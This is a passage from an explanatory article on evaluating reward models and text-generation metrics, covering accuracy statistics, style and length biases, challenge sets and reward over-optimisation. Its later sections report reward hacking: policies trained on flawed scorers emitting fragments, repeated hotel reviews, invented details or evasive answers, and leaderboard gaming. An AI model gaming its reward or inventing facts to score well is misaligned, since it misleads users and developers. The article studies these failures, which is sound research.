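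In a check of 417 papers, at least 12% did not report which COMET model they had used. The sacreCOMET package, from the same study, generates a short signature listing the Python and COMET versions, the numerical precision and the model. The signature lets readers see whether two scores are comparable, though it doesn't correct a bad setup.

Reward-model benchmarks could adopt signatures now, without new labels. A useful signature would also include the prompt given to an LLM judge, the rule for ties and the way the benchmark averages its sections. Such a signature would probably have explained the conflicting published scores for ArmoRM and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

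### The margin of error

A reward model's accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of items. If its accuracy is a and the benchmark has n independent items, the 95% interval is roughly

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

An agreement rate of 75% on 1,000 items has a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 2.7 points. For a rate near 50% on the 160 items of RewardBench 2's Precise Instruction Following section, the margin is 7.7 points. On PPE's 16,038 pairs with human votes, it is less than one point.

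Giving small sections the same weight as large ones makes an overall score less certain than weighting every item equally. If a model scored 75% on each section of RewardBench 2, and the Ties section worked like the others, the interval for the average of the sections would be about 2.4 points either way, compared with 2.0 for simple accuracy over all 1,865 items.

Two reward models usually face the same items, so comparing them item by item is more sensitive than comparing their separate intervals. Suppose model A scores 75% and model B 77% on the same 1,000 items:

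| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 730 | 20 |
| A wrong | 40 | 210 |

The 940 items on which both models are right or both are wrong don't show which is better. B alone is right on 40 of the other 60. If the two models were equally good, a split this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. The interval for B's lead is 0.5 to 3.5 points. If the models had been tested on separate sets of 1,000 items each, the same two-point lead would have had an interval from −1.7 to 5.7.

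The gain is large here because the two models mostly make the same mistakes. If A alone were right on 150 items and B alone on 170, the totals would be the same, but the interval would run from −1.5 to 5.5. Translation researchers have long used paired tests for the same reason. Using them for reward models only requires also having each model's result on each item, because we can't work out how often the models disagree from their two accuracies.

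A leaderboard also involves many comparisons at once. With 100 equally good models there are 4,950 pairs, and about 250 of them would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance.

None of these intervals accounts for errors in the labels. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) recommends reporting an upper bound on accuracy to allow for noisy human judgements. If 10% of a benchmark's pairs have randomly reversed labels, a perfect reward model scores about 90%, and a true 10-point gap between two models shrinks to 8 points. Adding more items would make the score more precise but wouldn't remove this error.

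### Calibration

Gehrmann argues that reward-model benchmarks should also measure calibration, because some training methods use the size of a score, which accuracy ignores. His example is DPO, which he describes as training on the difference between two answers' rewards. PPO is a better example because it uses scores from a separate reward model, while DPO computes the differences from the policy's own probabilities. In PPO, a reward model that ranks answers correctly but exaggerates some of the gaps between them can still push the policy too hard in one direction.

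Calibration can mean that a predicted probability matches how often the event happens. To test this, a developer can use the Bradley-Terry formula to predict how likely raters are to choose the higher-scoring answer in each pair, group the pairs by predicted probability, and compare the predictions with the raters' actual choices. Suppose the average prediction is 60% for 500 pairs and 90% for another 500, and raters choose the higher-scoring answer 58% and 75% of the time. The errors are 2 and 15 percentage points, or 8.5 on average.

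This test needs only chosen and rejected labels, so developers could already run it on PPE's human votes. The results would be harder to interpret on benchmarks whose labels record which answer is correct, because the probability that raters prefer an answer may differ from the probability that it is correct. Filtering also changes the result. RewardBench 2 removed factual questions on which two LLMs disagreed, so a reward model whose confidence is appropriate for factual questions in general could look underconfident on those that remain.

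Calibration can also mean that the same score indicates the same quality for every text. In 2026, WMT introduced a test of this that requires metrics to identify translations that need no correction. A translation counts as needing no correction if annotators score it at least 85 out of 100 and mark no errors. Teams can enter an ordinary metric by choosing one cut-off for its scores, but this works only if a given score indicates roughly the same quality on easy and hard texts.

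A reward model's scores need to be comparable across prompts when developers use a fixed cut-off to filter training data, but not when they use best-of-N, which compares answers to a single prompt. Researchers could test for this without new labels by using the maths and factuality sections of RewardBench 2, where answers are right or wrong regardless of the alternatives. They can't test for it with labels that record only which of two answers people preferred, because both answers may be good or both may be bad.

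### Is accuracy a system-level measure?

Gehrmann adds that choosing the highest-rated answer, as in RewardBench 2, "more closely matches a system-level assessment", and that benchmarks should report segment-level results instead. This seems to be a mistake. System-level measures average the scores before comparing them, but RewardBench 2 compares the answers to each prompt and then averages the results. Deutsch and colleagues call this "group-by-item" and class it as segment-level.

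The two kinds of measure can give opposite verdicts. Suppose people prefer system X's answer to system Y's on all three prompts, and a reward model gives these scores:

| Prompt | Reward for X | Reward for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 2.33 | 1.67 |

At the system level the reward model is right, because X has the higher average. But it scores the better answer higher on only one of the three prompts, so its accuracy is 33%. In RewardBench 2's Precise Instruction Following section, one model wrote all four answers to each prompt, so there aren't two systems to compare.

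The distinction matters because a developer who followed Gehrmann's advice literally would have nothing to change. He is right that accuracy ignores the gaps between scores, but not all segment-level measures have this limitation, since PDP is also segment-level and accounts for the gaps.

### Human scores for each answer

PDP would suit reward models trained for use with PPO, because a mistake about a very bad answer should count for more than a mistake about two similar ones. It is an open question whether PDP would predict PPO results better than accuracy does. Most reward-model benchmarks record which answer is better but not by how much, so PDP would have to treat the human difference as the same for every pair and couldn't distinguish a serious mistake from a trivial one. *DeepResearch RewardBench* began with numerical scores for its reports, but LLMs rather than people assigned them.

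In 2026, WMT planned to show annotators three translations at a time and have them mark the errors in each, then score each one from 0 to 100. Reward-model developers could collect scores in the same way, or keep the graded preferences they now reduce to "chosen" and "rejected".

Such scores would be noisy. When Tencent had ten professional annotators score the same translations, the standard deviation of the ten scores averaged 15.6 points. The mean of three annotators' scores would still have a standard error of about 9 points. Some of that variation comes from some annotators being stricter than others, and this part cancels out if the same people score every answer to a prompt.

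## Which irrelevant features raise the score?

Suppose the better answer is the longer one in 70% of a benchmark's pairs. A program that always picks the longer answer will have an accuracy of 70%, although it can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Length is a cue here, meaning a feature that correlates with quality on this test set but doesn't itself make an answer better. A learned scorer can pick up the same cue from its training data and agree with people because it favors longer answers, not because it recognizes better ones.

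If the developers balance the set, so that the better answer is longer in exactly half the pairs, the word counter drops to 50%, the same as guessing. Balancing can also reverse the order of two real reward models:

| Scorer | Accuracy when the better answer is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter | 70/30 set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counter | 100% | 0% | 70% | 50% |
| Model A, which partly relies on length | 85% | 55% | 76% | 70% |
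| Model B, which ignores length | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The balanced score alone doesn't show why model A gets only 70%, so it is better to publish the first two columns as well. Averaging those two accuracies also balances the score without discarding data. With 1,000 pairs and an accuracy of 75%, discarding 400 pairs to balance the set widens the margin of error from 2.7 to 3.5 points. Averaging keeps every pair and gives a margin of 2.9.

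### Metrics that favour their own translations

A scorer can also give higher scores to text that resembles its own output. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, point out that any metric without a reference implies an ideal output, which is the text it would score highest. The translation metric Prism-src, for example, scores a translation by the average log-probability that a translation model assigns to it, so its ideal translation is roughly what that model would write, including its mistakes. The German word "Kater" means both "tomcat" and "hangover". Prism-src gave −0.4 to a translation in which a man has "one powerful cat" and only −1.6 to the human translation, in which he has a hangover.

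Deutsch and colleagues searched for each metric's highest-scoring outputs and measured how closely the outputs of systems in WMT's 2019 competition resembled them. The average correlation between this resemblance and a system's score was 0.95 for Prism-src and 0.92 for COMET-QE, a learned metric.

These correlations are weaker evidence of harm than they look, because good systems will resemble a metric's ideal translation if that translation is good. An earlier study by Agrawal and colleagues found no sign that Prism-src ranked similar systems higher than they deserved, and Deutsch and colleagues accept that the bias may not have harmed those rankings. They also used other metrics, not human readers, to judge the ideal outputs. The scores for human translations are stronger evidence of harm. From German to English, Prism-src scored all but one of the competing systems above the human references.

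The argument also applies to a reward model, which receives only the input and the output. COMET-QE showed less bias against human translations, probably because it was trained on human ratings, including some of human translations. By the same reasoning, an LLM judge without such training may be more likely than a reward model trained on people's choices to favour answers like its own.

### Translations with a planted error

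Researchers test which features a metric responds to by building challenge sets, which pair texts that differ in a known way. *ACES*, by Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, presents one built for WMT's 2022 metrics competition. It has 36,476 examples covering 146 language pairs and 68 kinds of error or difficulty. Each example has a source, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one, and the metric should score the good one higher.

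In one example, the German source asks what "Brühe" (broth) means, and the reference asks what "stock" means. The good translation says "vegetable stock" and the incorrect one says "penny stock". BLEU gives them the same score because each adds one word that the reference lacks, in the same place. Only a metric that uses the German source can distinguish them. For other examples, a program deleted a phrase from the source and translated the full and shortened versions, which produced one complete translation and one with an omission.

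The good translation often has errors too, so looking for a flawless text isn't enough. Amrhein and colleagues also kept the easy examples, because a new metric may fail at something that older ones handled. After testing the competition's metrics, they advised developers to give more weight to the source and less to wording shared with the reference. Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025) add in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* that averages over large test sets give no insight into a metric's strengths and weaknesses. A challenge set can show these, but its designers choose how often each error occurs, so the results don't indicate how often a metric would be wrong in ordinary use.

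### Length in learned rewards

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly reward models respond to length. They trained reward models on three datasets: human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and dialogues with automatically generated labels (RLCD). They then retrained the models on data balanced for length.

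| Dataset | Accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Accuracy after balancing | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

Balancing removed the correlation on two datasets but lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points on all three, leaving the WebGPT reward model barely better than guessing. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from the length cue, since the preferred answer was slightly more often the longer one in every dataset. A data-augmentation method did better, cutting the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 with no loss of accuracy.

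The team also trained policies with a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length. On WebGPT, LLMs simulating human raters preferred the length-only policy's answers over those of the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained with the learned reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% for the length-only policy and 63% for the one trained with the learned reward model.

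Training towards a target length must have changed something besides length, because a simple preference for long answers doesn't explain the simulated raters' choices. On WebGPT, the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 230 for the policy trained with the learned reward. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the policy reached the target by being more descriptive. Still, the experiment shows that these reward models, built on a small LLM from 2023, were hardly more useful than a trivial rule.

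### Style crossed with correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark designed to separate style from correctness. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" comparisons, the styles match in the three "normal" ones, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in the three "hard" ones. A scorer that responded only to elaborate style would get 100% on the easy comparisons, 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones.

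| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The Skywork model had the highest average accuracy of nearly 40 scorers, but its accuracy fell by 42 points between the easy comparisons and the hard ones, where the wrong answer was more elaborate than the correct one. It scored 28.4% on hard maths comparisons and 30.7% on hard code comparisons, so it usually gave the wrong answer the higher reward. BTRM and SOLAR had almost the same average but opposite biases, with SOLAR doing better when the correct answer was the plainer one. Liu and colleagues ran these tests in 2024, and newer reward models may be less sensitive to style.

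The control for length isn't perfect. In the chat section, the detailed incorrect answers are about 16% longer on average than the detailed correct ones, so even the "normal" comparisons slightly penalise a reward model that favours length.

Giving length its own score didn't solve the problem. Nemotron rates correctness and verbosity separately, but its correctness ratings clearly separated right from wrong answers only in the safety section. In maths and code, the ratings for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

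Liu and colleagues describe RM-Bench scores as strongly correlated with how trained policies perform. The correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, but it came from only four reward models, each with results on three kinds of task. Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for maths and safety but normal accuracy for code. RM-Bench's design is useful for finding style bias whether or not that correlation holds.

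### Rewriting the same answers

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed the wording or layout of RewardBench's items in 28 ways that shouldn't alter which answer is better. Some edits are realistic, such as paraphrases and typos, while others are deliberately strange, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Wu and colleagues tested ten top models from RewardBench, and all types of model lost accuracy, in many cases falling below chance.

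The maths items produced the clearest result. Correct solutions gave the final answer in a LaTeX box and incorrect ones gave it under an "Answer" heading, so the format alone revealed the label. When the team swapped the two formats, a model's accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. A scorer that looked only at the format would have fallen from 100% to 0%, so such a model was using the format but also something more relevant.

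Wu and colleagues then trained two reward models, one in the standard way and one to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase.

| RewardBench section | Standard: original | Standard: rewritten | Paraphrase-trained: original | Paraphrase-trained: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
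| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrasing alone lowered the standard model's score by 5 to 12 points. These drops are more worrying than those from stranger edits, such as writing "bad" after each line of the correct code and "good" after each line of the incorrect code. But an LLM wrote the paraphrases and may sometimes have changed the meaning. The paraphrase-trained model's score fell less in every section, partly because it started lower. On the paraphrased items, it scored higher than the standard model in three sections and lower in Safety.

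Neither benchmark varies how confident an answer sounds. RM-Bench could easily test this with a confident and a hesitant version of each correct and incorrect answer. Answer order can affect only a judge that reads the answers together, because an ordinary reward model scores each one separately. Developers can test for this effect by presenting every pair in both orders. If a judge picks whichever answer comes first in 150 of 1,000 pairs and whichever comes second in 50, its verdict depends on the order in 20% of pairs. Across both orders, exactly half of its verdicts on those pairs are right.

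Researchers were still looking for a general remedy in 2026. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) write that reward models often overemphasise length, phrasing and style. Their reward model scores each answer as a weighted sum of its factor strengths, using the same weights for all answers. Training pushes most strengths and weights towards zero, so incidental features should drop out. Duan and colleagues report less over-optimisation and better results on unfamiliar data. But favouring fewer factors doesn't by itself identify which ones are incidental. If the longer answer wins 70% of the training pairs, length is a good predictor of the labels, so the model may well keep it.

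### When people want a longer answer

Length and style are sometimes part of what people want. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that a longer answer may be more informative, and headings help readers find a step in a long set of instructions. If people choose the longer answer 70% of the time because it tells them more, a balanced test set misrepresents their preferences. Accuracy on the original set then better predicts how often they will agree with the reward model, as long as the answers stay similar to those in the test. Training changes the answers, which is one reason *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, leaves the preference-based reward until last.

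It is harder to decide how much extra length should offset an error. In an example from RM-Bench, a reward model gave 4.48 to a one-sentence answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its reward only to 4.47. Adding seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer then raised its reward to 4.66. The added words are true and slightly informative, so a small increase is defensible, but few readers would accept one 19 times as large as the penalty for getting the main fact wrong.

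RM-Bench avoids most of this dispute in maths and code, where a correct solution should score higher than a wrong one regardless of formatting. A poem or a letter of condolence may have no correct answer to hold fixed while the style changes. Developers then have to decide how much length and formatting should count, and human choices are an imperfect guide because raters have their own biases.

### Sentinels for reward-model benchmarks

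In 2024, Perrella and colleagues introduced a way to test the meta-evaluation itself. They trained "sentinel" metrics on human ratings but withheld information that a metric needs. If a sentinel ranks high, something is wrong with the meta-evaluation. The translation-only metric that ranked sixth of 26 under accuracy with ties is one of these sentinels. Dilanni and Deutsch attribute its high rank to minor errors. When they built an artificial metric for each type of error, those that detected frequent errors ranked higher under accuracy with ties, while those that detected serious errors ranked higher under PDP. The sentinel probably detected many small fluency errors, which annotators penalise lightly.

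Two other sentinels take only the source or only the reference as input, so they give every translation of a sentence the same score. They still ranked 13th and 15th, ahead of BERTScore and BLEU, when Dilanni and Deutsch calculated a single Pearson correlation over all translations of all sentences. Difficult sentences tend to get worse translations, so the source or reference alone partly predicts quality. When the calculation compared only translations of the same sentence, as PDP does, these sentinels scored zero.

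Benchmark developers could include similar sentinels for reward models:

| Sentinel | What it reads | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Word counter | The length of each answer | Better answers are usually longer or usually shorter |
| Format detector | Headings, lists and answer markers | Layout reveals the label |
| Prompt-blind reward model | The answers without the prompt | Items don't test whether an answer fits the request |
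| Prompt-only reward model | The prompt without the answers | A test with one cut-off for all prompts rewards recognising hard questions |

Parts of this test already exist. Singhal and colleagues checked how often the longer answer was preferred in their datasets, and the format swap in *reWordBench* shows what a format detector could exploit. Neither check involves training a reward model without the prompt and ranking it on a benchmark, which would be the closest equivalent of the translation-only sentinel.

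A prompt-blind model can score above chance for good reason. In RewardBench 2's triangle item, one wrong answer states that 80° is greater than 90°, which anyone can see is false without reading the question. On such items, the model's score is best compared with those of ordinary reward models. But in the Focus section, the wrong answers respond to altered versions of the prompt, so a prompt-blind score well above chance (25%) would indicate a flaw.

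Safety sections need a sentinel that only detects refusals. RM-Bench has 284 harmful requests, where the refusal is the correct choice, and 157 harmless requests that sound alarming, where it is the wrong one. A program that always chose the refusal would score 64% if every request counted equally, but only 50% if the two groups had equal weight.

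## What happens when a metric becomes the training target?

A benchmark tests a scorer on answers that already exist. In training, the policy keeps writing new answers, so it can find answers that the scorer overrates, as Goodhart's law predicts. NLG researchers encountered this problem when they began using BLEU and ROUGE as rewards, several years before anyone trained a chatbot with RLHF.

### Summaries trained on ROUGE

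Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained three versions of a news summariser. The first learned to predict each word of human-written summaries. The second had the same training, followed by reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that a summary and its reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The third version was trained on both objectives at once. Crowdworkers then rated summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10, giving each summary five ratings.

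| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both objectives | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Of the summarization model versions that Paulus and colleagues tested, the one with the highest ROUGE scores was by far the least readable. Its summary of a Formula 1 report ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has" and "In 11 races". That summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words. The summary from the version trained on word prediction was mostly in full sentences but scored 41.6. Their abstract reports both a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and better human ratings, although the two results come from different versions.

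Adding word prediction solved the readability problem because it penalises text that a person would be unlikely to write. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy has a similar effect in RLHF.

*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) argues that using ROUGE as both the training reward and the evaluation metric probably amplifies its flaws. It also reports that a learned reward produced more relevant summaries. According to Gehrmann, metrics that compare meaning have greatly reduced this kind of reward hacking.

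### Gains that may not come from the reward

A higher BLEU score after training doesn't prove that the system learned from the reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) studied REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that samples words and raises their probability in proportion to their reward. In one simulation they gave every word the same reward, so there was nothing to learn, yet most updates still raised the probability of the words that were already most probable. Other researchers had already improved text generators just by making their choices less random, so this effect might raise BLEU by itself.

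In another simulation, one word earned a higher reward than the rest. After 100,000 steps, it had become the model's top choice only if it had started in second place. In a real translation system, when the correct word wasn't the top choice, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time. Training that system on BLEU raised its score only slightly, from 30.31 to 30.73, although the gain was consistent across trials.

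*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) disputes part of this explanation. Rescaling the rewards improved BLEU without concentrating the probabilities any further, so concentration can't account for all the gains. The constant reward is still a useful control. Developers of reward models could train one policy on a constant or random reward and subtract its improvement from that of the policy trained on the reward model.

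### Universal translations

Training on learned metrics led to a stranger failure. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation systems on several metrics, one at a time. For every sentence, the system produced 12 candidate translations, the metric scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Training an English-German translation system on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero. For much of the test set, the system output a garbled German hotel review praising the location and the staff. Two nearly identical versions of the review made up 1,075 of the 3,003 translations. BLEURT gave the review 0.87 when the reference translation was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you."

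The system's training data contained many hotel reviews, which made such sentences easy to produce. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT did not penalize them because its own training data came partly from similar material. A system trained on BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, instead produced "Mallorca!" over and over.

Training on BLEURT worked normally for translation into English, and training on COMET never caused a collapse. But comparing BLEURT's scores with human ratings of ordinary translations would not have exposed its flaw, because ordinary systems don't produce the same hotel review over and over.

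### Choosing and evaluating with related metrics

A metric can distort its later scores even if nobody trains on it. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for cases where the same metric, or a related one, is used both to shape a system's output and to evaluate it. One example is minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which the system writes 20 candidate translations and keeps the one that agrees best with the others, as scored by a metric. The table shows results for English-to-Chinese translation.

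| Metric that picked the translation | chrF | BLEU | COMET-22 | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| COMET-22 | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

Translations chosen using either COMET-22 or BLEURT scored clearly higher on the metric used to choose them and slightly lower on the other. BLEU also fell, but this doesn't prove that the translations got worse, since human evaluators have generally favoured decoding that uses a metric to choose translations. The gain on the chosen metric is probably real but exaggerated. Pombal and colleagues compared COMET with human scores and found that COMET overrated translations from a system that had used COMET to choose them.

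LLM judges had the same problem. When Prometheus 2 picked Chinese-to-English translations, the average rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8. The effect was milder when metrics only selected training data. By most metrics, selected data beat a random sample, but each metric ranked the system trained on its own selection first, so it was hard to tell which selection was best.

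### The shape of over-optimisation

In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used best-of-N to choose summaries by either ROUGE or a reward model trained on human preferences, and had people judge the results. Quality peaked sooner and at a lower level with ROUGE. The reward model did better, but as they trained policies harder against it, people's preference for the summaries first rose and then fell.

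Tracing such curves in detail would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

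They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is how far a policy has moved from its starting point:

KL = average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new policy's answers

Here π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the new and starting policies give answer y. For best-of-N, no measurement is needed, because KL = log N − (N − 1)/N. With d = √KL, two curves described the gain in gold reward:

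best-of-N: R = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a is how fast quality improves at first, and b is how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. For best-of-N, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, which is zero at the peak, d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1).

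The next table applies the best-of-N formula to two imaginary reward models, both with a = 1.

| N | d | Gold gain if b = 0.2 | Gold gain if b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

Doubling b lowers the best N from about 1,400 to 12. With the better reward model, going past the best N to 60,000 lowers the true reward only slightly, because d grows slowly with N. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

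Larger proxies had smaller values of b, and more training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones but peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so KL can't be used to compare how hard the two methods have optimised.

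The simplest explanation, that the proxy's errors are independent, normally distributed noise, can't account for the fall after the peak. With such noise, quality would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but a policy can learn to write answers far longer than any in that data. The universal translations are an extreme case of this.

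The study's main weakness is that it uses a gold model in place of human judges. Any bias the gold model learned from human labellers counts as quality, and because the gold and proxy models share an architecture, they may also share errors. Real over-optimisation could therefore be worse than these curves show.

### Evidence since 2022

Overoptimization also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and similar methods, and finds that the reinforcement-learning curve fits them too when quality is measured by GPT-4's verdicts. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-N curve, fits about equally well, so it is unclear from the data which formula is right.

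Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data. In a simplified model, they prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true reward among answers, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once KL passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this ceiling. Data raises it very slowly. Even with p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 lifts it by only 37%.

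Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. The best achievable gold reward grew roughly with √(log M), which explained 97–99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. They list tests with human preferences and with actual policy training as future work.

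In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies and measured their quality with two gold reward models. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, which levelled off instead of falling. They also compared two proxies with similar accuracy, neither of which checked facts. One gave extra reward for confident details and the other for appearing diligent. Policies trained on the first invented details about things that don't exist in 97–100% of test questions, while those trained on the second dodged 67–98% of factual questions.

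### The Chatbot Arena dispute

A leaderboard can become a target in the same way. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, on Chatbot Arena, where it reached second place. The public version later ranked 32nd. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the launch. They objected that a company could test many variants and publish only the best score. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and replied that any developer could test models before release, and that doing so helps find the version people like most.

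Both sides have a point, because testing many variants can select for luck as well as for traits that voters like. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants and each score has a standard error of 5 points. The top scorer will appear about 10 points better than it is by luck, and new votes will remove that advantage. But if a variant wins because voters enjoy its chatty style, it will keep its lead in new votes. The score then accurately measures what these voters like, but whether a higher score means a better model depends on what the model is for.

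Gehrmann cites Singh and colleagues' warning against relying on a single leaderboard and argues that the field should keep many different targets. Having many makes each one less rewarding to exploit, although companies will still advertise the ones they win.

### Held-out evaluators

The standard advice is to evaluate with a scorer that was not used in training. This works only if the two scorers make different mistakes. Suppose that true quality accounts for 50% of the variance in a reward model's scores, errors it shares with the held-out evaluator for 30%, and errors of its own for 20%. If all three are independent and normally distributed, a 10-point gain in reward consists of 5 points of quality, 3 of shared error and 2 of the reward model's own error. The held-out evaluator's score will rise by 8 points, which excludes the reward model's own error but overstates the 5-point gain in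 quality by 60%.

Metrics often share errors. Pombal and colleagues found that choosing translations with BLEURT also distorted COMET's scores, though less than choosing with COMET did. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the scores of metrics built on the same pretrained language model tended to rise and fall together during training. Yan and colleagues caught the hotel reviews that training on BLEURT produced because other metrics scored them very low, and they acknowledge that their method can't find a defect that all the metrics share.

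The evaluator should ideally have a different base model, different training data and a different way of scoring, not just a different company's name. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues found that a reward model from the same family as the policy gave it a bonus of about 0.1 standard deviations. The bonus didn't grow during training, so it should largely cancel out in comparisons between two versions of one policy, but not between policies from different families.

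Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the distorted scores. Their method, MintAdjust, learns how COMET's scores relate to those of other metrics on systems that didn't use COMET, then predicts the COMET score the affected system should have received. For most language pairs, it ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics. But it can't correct an error that the other metrics share. An evaluator is also no longer held out if developers repeatedly use its scores to choose between training runs.

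### Ensembles

In translation, Yan and colleagues prevented the collapse by averaging BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET, which eliminated the repeated hotel reviews. In this case, using a different scoring method mattered more than using a different base model. BERTScore builds on the same language model as BLEURT, but it compares texts word by word, so a hotel review can't match an unrelated reference.

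An ensemble of similar reward models gives less protection. In the example above, averaging five models that share the 30% error but have independent private errors cuts the private part from 20 to 4, which raises the real share of any gain from 50% to 60%. More models can't raise it past 62.5%, because the shared error never averages out. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study whose title describes this result: ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

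A redesigned reward model might do better. In best-of-N tests by Duan and colleagues, the answers an ordinary reward model chose got worse by the gold score as KL increased, while those their sparse model chose did not. Two experts also compared 50 pairs of answers from the untrained policy and a policy trained with the sparse model, without knowing which policy wrote which answer. The trained policy won 51% and lost 31% on average, but one expert's verdicts were close to even. Neither policy was trained with an ordinary reward model, so this comparison can't show that the sparse model prevents more reward hacking than an ordinary one.

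### Fresh labels and audits

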